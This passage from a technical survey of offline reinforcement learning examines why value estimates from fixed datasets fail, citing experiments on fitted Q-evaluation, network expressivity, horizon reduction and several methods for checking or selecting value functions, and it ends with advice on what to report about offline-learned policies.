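FQE did worse, and in some cases its error grew exponentially from round to round. The experimenters also tested whether FQE, given data from a weaker policy, could at least tell the good policy from the weaker one. In 19 of 24 comparisons its error was larger than the true gap between the two policies, and in nine of them the error exceeded 1,000. All four comparisons on HalfCheetah, where the gaps were large, succeeded. These figures are favorable to FQE because the experimenters chose the regularization penalty that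 gave the smallest true error, which nobody can do with only a fixed dataset.

This design rules out most other explanations. The policy is fixed, so the target contains no maximum. Linear regression has an exact solution, so optimization isn't the problem. The policy's own transitions make up at least a third of every dataset, so no state-action pair is more than three times as common under the policy as in the data. The remaining explanation combines a function class that probably isn't closed under backups with sampling noise that repeated backups amplify. Wang and colleagues did not measure the inherent Bellman error, so this diagnosis is an inference.

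They also adapt the earlier small-shift condition for FQE to discounted problems. In every direction, the average squared feature of the next state must be less than 1/γ² times that of the data, so at γ = 0.99 it can be only about 2% larger. The error grew exponentially in a simulation with 100 random features and 200 transitions, even though the transitions had no noise and the class represented the target exactly.

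The experiment covers only frozen features. A network that keeps learning might adapt its features to the new data. Van der Laan and Kallus's reweighted FQE (2025) addresses the same instability but needs accurate density ratios.

### Simple dynamics with complicated values

Whether a network is large enough depends on the problem. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) constructs problems whose dynamics are very simple but whose optimal values are too complicated for any network of reasonable size to represent.

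The state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary, and H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon. Action 0 shifts the digits one place to the left and drops the first. Action 1 does the same, then adds 2^−H and drops the whole part if the result reaches 1. The learner receives a reward of 1 whenever the first digit is 1, and a small penalty of 2(γ^(H−1) − γ^H) for taking action 1. For each action, the graph of the next state against the current state has at most three straight pieces.

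Suppose H = 4, so γ = 0.75, and the state is 0.10100. Action 0 leads to 0.0100 and action 1 to 0.0101. The extra 1 reaches the front four steps after the action, so it adds 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32 to the discounted return, more than the 0.21 penalty for action 1. If the fifth digit had been a 1, action 1 would have turned it into a 0. The best policy therefore takes action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 is 0.

Q* is a fractal, and the optimal policy has 2^(H+1) pieces. For H = 4, the optimal action changes every 1/32, which gives 32 pieces. The number rises to about 2 million at γ = 0.95 and 2.5 × 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99.

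Dong and colleagues prove that to earn even 92% of the optimal reward, a piecewise linear policy needs a number of pieces exponential in H. A network with one hidden layer of d units can produce at most d + 1 pieces, so its width must be exponential in H. The same is true for any fixed number of layers. A network with about H layers could represent Q*, because each layer can carry out one backup, but in experiments such networks were hard to train even on a toy problem.

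A small network can therefore model the environment exactly while the learner's function class still doesn't contain the values. If the learner uses the model to plan k steps ahead before it uses its value estimate, the estimate needs only 2^(H−k+1) pieces, half as many for each extra step. But trying every sequence of actions takes 2^k evaluations, so the simpler estimate requires more computation.

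The same paper reports that this also happens in random problems outside the construction. Among 1,000 problems with a horizon of ten steps and dynamics of at most four pieces, 8.6% had an optimal policy with more than 100 pieces. When the generator favored dynamics with larger fluctuations, 68.7% had an optimal policy with more than 1,000 pieces. On one such problem, a deep Q-network with 16,384 hidden units failed to find a near-optimal policy after a million trajectories, while planning three steps ahead with a learned model came close to the optimum.

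The paper attributes the failure to a lack of expressive power, but its results leave this uncertain. Q* had about 40,000 pieces on this problem, more than the network could represent, but the optimal policy had only 765, and a network with 16,384 units can represent a function whose greedy policy has that many pieces. Either the class contained a good policy but not the right values, or training failed to find what the class contained, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

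It is also unclear whether realistic tasks have this property. Dong and colleagues looked at several robot benchmarks and found none where a large enough network could not represent a Q-function with the best known performance. They also note that the reverse can happen, since an environment's dynamics may be complicated in ways that don't affect reward.

### A billion transitions on long tasks

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested the optimistic argument on a much larger scale in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*. They used four of the hardest tasks from OGBench, a suite of simulated robot tasks with fixed datasets. In one, a robot arm has to rearrange eight cubes. In two others, it presses buttons to solve "Lights Out" puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, and in the last, a humanoid has to find its way through a giant maze. They generated up to a billion transitions per task, about a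 thousand times the usual amount.

None of four standard methods (three offline reinforcement learning methods and one that imitates the data) solved all four tasks, and all failed completely on the eight-cube task. Performance often leveled off far below 100% as the data grew. With two cubes or a 16-button puzzle, the same methods generally improved with more data.

A larger network did not master the tasks either. With 591 million parameters, 35 times the usual size, it took eight days to train and improved some results. Park and colleagues also tried transformers, ten value networks instead of two, weight decay, smaller learning rates, slower target updates, larger batches and five times as much training. Some of these changes helped on the maze, but none helped substantially across all the tasks.

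Poor coverage is an unlikely explanation, because other methods made progress on all four tasks with the same data. Success with two cubes is weaker evidence, since it does not prove that the data cover eight cubes.

One experiment used a combination lock to isolate the effect of the horizon. The lock is a row of states. In each state, one action moves the learner forward and the other sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the learner reaches the end. The data cover all states and actions evenly. The experiment compared an ordinary deep Q-network with one that uses 64-step targets, on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. On each lock, both networks have the same Q* to learn.

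The two networks fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step version ended much further from Q*, and its errors increased with distance from the goal. Its performance also fell faster as the lock got longer. This can happen because errors accumulate across backups. If each backup adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, 4,096 one-step backups accumulate an error of about 41, while 64 backups of 64 steps accumulate 0.64. A low training error on the targets therefore doesn't show that the values are right.

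Larger networks and lower learning rates improved the one-step version little, if at all. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a much larger network with a very low learning rate might still succeed.

### What a shorter horizon gains

Replacing one-step targets with n-step targets improved results on many of the robot tasks without any change in network size. Shortening the policy's horizon helped on a different set of tasks. To shorten it, a high-level policy picks a subgoal n steps ahead, and a low-level policy picks the actions to reach it. On the task with eight cubes, no method without this division scored above zero.

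Park and colleagues combine both ideas in SHARSA. It proposes several subgoals by imitating the data, picks the one with the highest estimated value, and then imitates the logged actions that lead there. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods with meaningful success on all four tasks, but neither mastered all four.

Using n-step targets assumes that the logged actions within each segment are nearly optimal, because the rewards in the segment come from the logged behavior. Chung, Lee and Oh (2026) try to remove this assumption in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*. Their universal horizon model (UHM) takes a state, an action and a number n, and directly samples a state that the current policy might reach n steps later. The learner can then use long backups that follow the current policy, without running a one-step model n times and accumulating its errors.

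They compared UHM with four alternatives that share its other design choices. One uses one-step backups, one runs a one-step model repeatedly, and one takes long backups along the logged trajectories. The last uses a geometric horizon model (GHM), which also predicts distant states directly but gives no control over how far ahead they lie. On 25 long tasks, each with 10 million transitions, the success rates in percent were:

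| Tasks (five of each) | One-step backups | Repeated one-step model | Logged trajectories | GHM | UHM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cubes | 4 | 12 | 1 | 44 | 56 |
| Four cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 16 |
| Puzzle, 20 buttons | 7 | 5 | 14 | 17 | 16 |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 11 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 2 | 5 | 46 | 4 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 13 | 16 | 22 |

Long backups along logged trajectories beat one-step backups on average only because of the maze. On the other four task groups they average 5%, about the same as one-step backups. UHM does far better with cubes but reaches only 10% in the maze, where Chung and colleagues suspect that an accurate model is hard to learn. On 25 other tasks with highly suboptimal data, long backups along logged trajectories did no better than one-step backups (23% for both), while UHM reached 39%.

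UHM still bootstraps. It learns its prediction for n + 1 steps from its own prediction for n steps, so errors can build up in the predicted states instead of in the values.

Shortening the horizon can also make it impossible to tell an optimal policy from a worse one, even in simple deterministic problems with unlimited data. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this for learners restricted to segments of fixed length.

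### Which experiments separate the causes?

| Experiment | What it excludes or controls | What could still explain the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, exact FQI | Missing data and noise | Misspecified backups, optimization trouble, overestimation |
| Van Hasselt and colleagues, four targets | Varies overestimation and the target network separately | Capacity, data and optimization together |
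| Wang and colleagues, fixed features | The maximum, optimization trouble, missing data from the evaluated policy | An incomplete class, amplified noise |
| Dong and colleagues, random problem | A shortage of trajectories | Values too complicated for the network, optimization trouble |
| Park and colleagues, combination lock | Missing data, and any difference in Q* | Errors in each backup, whatever their source |

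The fixed-feature experiment comes closest to isolating misspecification, but it uses a linear class. The combination lock shows something similar for a trained network. The 64-step version got much closer to Q* than the one-step version did with a network of the same size, so the network could represent a better function than the one-step version found. A failure to represent Q* therefore does not explain the gap between them. The gap may come from intermediate backups that the network fits poorly, from the maximum, which the one-step version applies 64 times as often, or from training itself.

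Optimization is the hardest of these to rule out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) found that a gradient step in a larger network changes the estimate by an amount that differs more from the TD error it is meant to correct. ConQUR avoided part of the problem by retraining only the last layer of its Atari networks. No experiment has yet separated the causes for the billion-transition tasks. Fu and colleagues' comparison would partly separate them, but it requires Q*, which nobody can compute for a robot with eight cubes.

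## How can one tell from a fixed dataset whether the class is adequate?

Someone with only a log of past decisions can measure a learned function's Bellman error on the logged transitions, which is the gap between the function and its own backup, but they can't compare the function with Q*.

### Why a small Bellman error proves little

Write Δ for the value error, f − Q^π. Since Q^π equals its own backup,

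Bellman error at (s,a) = Δ(s,a) − γ · E[Δ(s′,a′)].

Errors of the same sign in successive states therefore partly cancel in the Bellman error. At γ = 0.99, a value function that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of 1 everywhere. One that is 1 too high or 1 too low at random also has an average absolute Bellman error of 1. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) gives both examples and proves that if the absolute Bellman error averages 1 over the policy's own visits, the average value error can be anything from about 0.5 to 100.

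Even that range requires data on every state-action pair the policy visits. In the two-state example of Amortila, Jiang and Xie, the log contains only transitions from state A, and every weight w has zero Bellman error on those transitions, however wrong its values are.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on simulated robots with deterministic dynamics, where a single next state gives the exact Bellman error. They trained networks by Bellman-residual minimization and by FQE to evaluate an expert policy, using logs from increasingly noisy versions of it. Value errors are fractions of the average true value:

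| Task and noise in the logged policy | Residual minimization: squared Bellman error | Value error | FQE: squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, none | 0.96 | 0.03 | 39 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,376 | 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, none | 1.11 | 0.06 | 46 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 138 | 0.03 |
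| Humanoid, 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 484 | 0.10 |

FQE had the smaller value error on every off-policy dataset across all five tasks, although its squared Bellman error was 5 to about 7,000 times as large. FQE's training loss tracked value error no better than the Bellman error did. With on-policy data, however, the Bellman error correlated strongly with value error among functions trained by the same algorithm.

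### Comparing estimates with logged returns

If the log contains whole episodes, one can use FQE to evaluate the policy that collected the data and compare its estimates with the recorded returns, which is how Monte Carlo regression exposed the error in the value that states u and v shared. It's best to compare averages within groups of similar states, because single returns are noisy and an overall average lets overestimates cancel underestimates. The log normally covers the policy that collected it well, so a large gap suggests a problem with the class or the training rather than missing data.

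A small gap between FQE's estimates and the logged returns for the logged policy is little evidence that the class is adequate for other policies. In one version of the chain with estimates w and 2w, the program can either stay in state 2 or return to state 1. All rewards are zero, and the logged policy picks each action half the time, so a third of the data come from state 1. When FQE evaluates the logged policy at γ = 0.95, each round multiplies w by 0.84, and the estimates soon match the logged returns of zero. When it uses the same class and data to evaluate the policy that always stays, with importance weights of 2 for staying and 0 for returning, each round multiplies w by 1.06, so the estimates diverge.

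### Fitting the same targets with a richer class

Another check is whether a more flexible regressor can predict what the class leaves unexplained. *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Tucker and colleagues, 2022) turns this check into an algorithm called ModBE. It runs FQI with a small class, then fits the same targets with a larger class that contains the small one. If the larger class reduces the held-out loss by more than sampling error could explain, ModBE rejects the small class. Noise in the targets adds the same amount to both losses, so it doesn't bias the comparison.

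On the original two-state chain with w = 1 and γ = 0.95, the best fit in the class has a mean squared error of 0.36, while a table fits both targets exactly, so the test rejects the class. It would also reject the class at γ = 0.5, where FQE converges to the right answer, so a rejection doesn't prove that the class will make FQE fail.

The test can also miss real problems:

- It covers only the backups that arise during the run. If FQE starts at w = 0 on this chain, every target is zero and the class looks perfect.
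- It examines the class rather than the update rule. Baird's class passes because it can represent every backup, yet TD diverges with it.
- The richer regressor may be inadequate too. In the example of Foster and colleagues, it would have to learn which states are planted, and the states rarely repeat.

If the data cover all policies, ModBE loses about as much reward as FQI would with the smallest complete class, up to constants and logarithms. In experiments, it matched the best class on CartPole but struggled to do so on MountainCar. Rejecting the small class doesn't show that the next one is adequate, because a larger class can be further from complete.

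In *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (2023), Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues use regression to choose among trained Q-functions. For each candidate, they train a separate network to predict its backup, tune that network on held-out data, and measure the gap between the candidate and the prediction. They tested this on 12 datasets from four Atari games, mostly with 100 candidates per dataset. On a scale from the worst five policies (0%) to the best five (100%), their top five choices averaged 95% on Pong, 81% on Breakout, 69% on Asterix and 65% on Seaquest. Choosing by squared TD error gave 87%, 64%, 60% and 47%.

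These results seem to conflict with those of Fujimoto and colleagues, but the test conditions were more favorable. All the Atari candidates came from variants of one algorithm, and the logs covered a network's whole training run, so they contained varied behavior. Zitovsky and colleagues also stress that some candidates must already have a low Bellman error. Among the high-error candidates in their four-state test problem, the one with the lowest error earned only 0.185, while another earned 0.953. Their guarantee is also weak when some pairs are rare. If the rarest pair makes up 0.1% of the data, γ = 0.9 and the Bellman error is 0.01, the bound on lost reward is 2,000, but no policy can lose more than 10 when rewards are between 0 and 1. The Atari computation took almost a week per dataset on six GPUs.

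### Refitting under different data weights

If the class contains Q^π, TD's fixed point is Q^π however the data are weighted, except in singular cases. So if reweighting the data changes the estimate by more than sampling noise would, that suggests the class is misspecified. To gauge the noise, one can refit on random resamples with the weights unchanged.

In the sign-flip example, the estimate for state 1 falls from 1.02 to 0.84 as that state's share of the data rises from 10% to 30%. With an exact class, it would stay at 1. Reweighting the data for this test can add noise, which can be measured by the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Reducing state 1's share from 30% to 10% leaves an effective sample size that is 84% of the original, so the test would add little noise.

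Recording the greedy actions at each weighting also helps. In Banerjee and Gopalan's first bandit, the estimates change with the weighting, but the greedy action is always right. In Weaver and Baxter's example, the ranking is wrong under every weighting, so a choice that stays the same across weightings can still be wrong. No weighting can make up for transitions missing from the log.

### Choosing among candidates by tournament

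A learner with several candidate Q-functions, from different classes or settings, can compare them in pairs, as BVFT does. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces LSTD-Tournament, which does not need BVFT's partitions. It multiplies a candidate's TD error on each transition by another candidate's value, averages over the data, and scores the candidate by its largest absolute average. For Q^π, all these averages are zero apart from noise. The number of samples needed grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ for BVFT, but the guarantee assumes that Q^π is among the candidates.

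Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, drop that assumption. Their method, pairwise Bellman validation (PBV), multiplies the TD error of Q_i by the difference h = Q_i − Q_j. If Q_j is close to Q^π, this difference is close to the error of Q_i. The score of Q_i is the largest value, over all j, of

|average of h · (TD error of Q_i)| − ¼ · |average of h · (h − γh′)|,

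where h′ is h at the next state under the policy. The second term keeps a very bad Q_j from spoiling the score of a good Q_i.

With unlimited data, the winner's error is at most the best candidate's error plus 2/κ times the best candidate's Bellman error. Here κ is a lower bound on |average of h · (h − γh′)| divided by the average of h², where h is the difference between any other candidate and the best one, and h′ is that difference at the next step. In the sign-flip example, κ = |0.4 − 1.2p|/(4 − 3p), so 2/κ is 26 at p = 0.1 and about 1,500 at p = 0.33. The guarantee is therefore very weak where TD's error becomes very large. A version that weights the data by estimated density ratios does not require κ to be positive, but its bound depends on the errors in those ratios.

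The experiments measured the winner's average error in the policy's value. Errors on Hopper are in units of reward, and those in the last column are fractions of the range between the worst and best policies:

| Method of choosing | Hopper, main settings | Hopper, poor coverage | Four robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBV | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.60 |
| LSTD-Tournament, basic version | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.59 |
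| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.73 |

A tournament always produces a winner, even if every candidate is poor. On the four robot tasks, the winner's error was about 60% of the range of policy values, which is too large for most decisions between policies.

### Calibration

A value estimate is Bellman calibrated if, among the states that receive the same estimate, the average target equals that estimate. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) proposes this as a minimal requirement. Many wrong estimates meet it, as do the true values. On the three-step chain, FQE with constant functions settled at 8.33, which gives targets of 7.5, 7.5 and 10. These average 8.33, so the estimate is perfectly calibrated even though the true values are 8.1, 9 and 10.

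The value error is at most √C/(1 − γ) times the sum of the calibration error and the refinement error, where C measures coverage. The calibration error can be estimated from transitions. The refinement error is what would remain if each distinct estimate were replaced with the best possible value, and measuring it requires the true values. The proposed correction groups states by their current estimate and gives each group a new value. It can't help in the chain, where all three states have the same estimate and are therefore in one group.

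*Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* groups states by their predicted error instead. The algorithm, GBC, trains a model of the error on a small sample collected by running the policy of interest. It then uses the larger log to compute a correction for each group, adds it to the original estimate, and repeats this with the updated targets.

On the chain, the result depends on how GBC learns the errors. Observed returns give errors of −0.23, 0.67 and 1.67 for A, B and C, so each state gets its own group and the corrected values are exact. One-step TD errors are −0.83, −0.83 and 1.67, so A and B stay in the same group. GBC then settles at 8.18 for A and B and 10 for C, which leaves B 0.82 too low. When GBC uses returns, the refinement error is at most the error of the error model, and the original class doesn't have to satisfy realizability or completeness. When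 it uses TD errors, the bound keeps an inherent Bellman error term, which may not shrink as the number of samples grows.

The experiments used TD errors. The next table gives root mean square errors, with those for the customer simulator multiplied by 1 − γ:

| Problem | Original estimate | Calibrated by estimate | Error model added directly | GBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer simulator, neural network | 0.833 | 0.718 | 0.741 | 0.608 |
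| Synthetic problem | 0.429 | 0.451 | 0.474 | 0.364 |
| HalfCheetah | 25.66 | 29.48 | 23.43 | 22.98 |
| Hopper | 4.95 | 5.02 | 4.60 | 4.58 |
| Walker2d | 7.20 | 7.44 | 6.79 | 6.69 |

GBC improved every estimate, but by only 7% to 10% on the three robot tasks, where simply adding the error model did nearly as well. It also needs new data, from 100 transitions on the synthetic problem to about 10,000 on the simulator, so someone who can't run the policy at all can't use it in this form. The guarantee requires the log to contain every action the policy takes and to cover the relevant states.

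### Why pessimism addresses only one of the two failures

Coverage fails when the log lacks transitions the policy needs, whereas the class is misspecified when it can't fit the values or backups that matter. In the example with one logged transition, the estimates of 100 and 100/γ pass every check on the class because the only target matches its estimate exactly. Counting transitions reveals the coverage failure, since the log contains none out of the second state. For large problems, Steier suggests estimating density ratios or ridge leverage scores, which measure how poorly the logged features cover a new feature vector's direction.

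Pessimism lowers the estimates for actions that are rare in the log, for example by subtracting c/√n from the value of an action seen n times. It would help on the three-step chain, where the learner valued leaving at 8 instead of 4 and had no transition to correct the error. With no data on leaving, a pessimistic learner gives it the lowest possible value and goes on instead of leaving.

Misspecification can cause overestimates even for actions that appear often in the log. In the tree of depth one, the learner estimated the value of an action at 0.6 when its true value was 0.3. The estimate was above the safe action's 0.5. If the log contains the overrated action 1,000 times and c = 1, the penalty lowers the estimate by only 0.03, to 0.57, so the learner still enters the tree and receives 0.3. With 100 times as much data, the penalty falls to 0.003, but the action is still overrated by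 0.3.

It also doesn't help to take the lowest value among all functions that fit the data nearly as well as the best one, because with more data these functions converge to the same wrong fit. One could keep more functions to allow for misspecification, as Li and Yang do for optimistic learners, but the allowance depends on the size of the misspecification, which can't be determined from the counts.

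*Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization* (2021) separates three sources of error: how well a class approximates the target, how complex the class is, and how well the data cover what it needs. In ordinary regression, a learner can balance the first two almost optimally. The paper proves that no selection method can balance all three almost optimally when choosing a policy from fixed data.

### What to state about a policy learned offline

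Anyone who presents a policy learned from a fixed dataset should state what the method requires of its function class. FQI usually requires that the class can nearly fit the backups of its own functions, while one step of improvement from Monte Carlo regression requires only that the class can fit the logged policy's values. Reporting that the network is large does not state such a requirement. They should also state whether the data must cover all policies or only the chosen one, and give the evidence, such as the effective sample size after reweighting and how often the policy's actions lead to states with little data.

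A write-up of the results should include every check and its outcome, even the failures, along with the number of candidates compared and the data held out for choosing among them. Readers also need to know whether anyone tuned the method by running policies in the real environment. Zitovsky and colleagues note that this is typical in offline research, although it undermines the purpose of learning offline. Where coverage is poor, Steier advises giving an interval for the policy's value instead of a single estimate, and not deploying the policy until more data are available.
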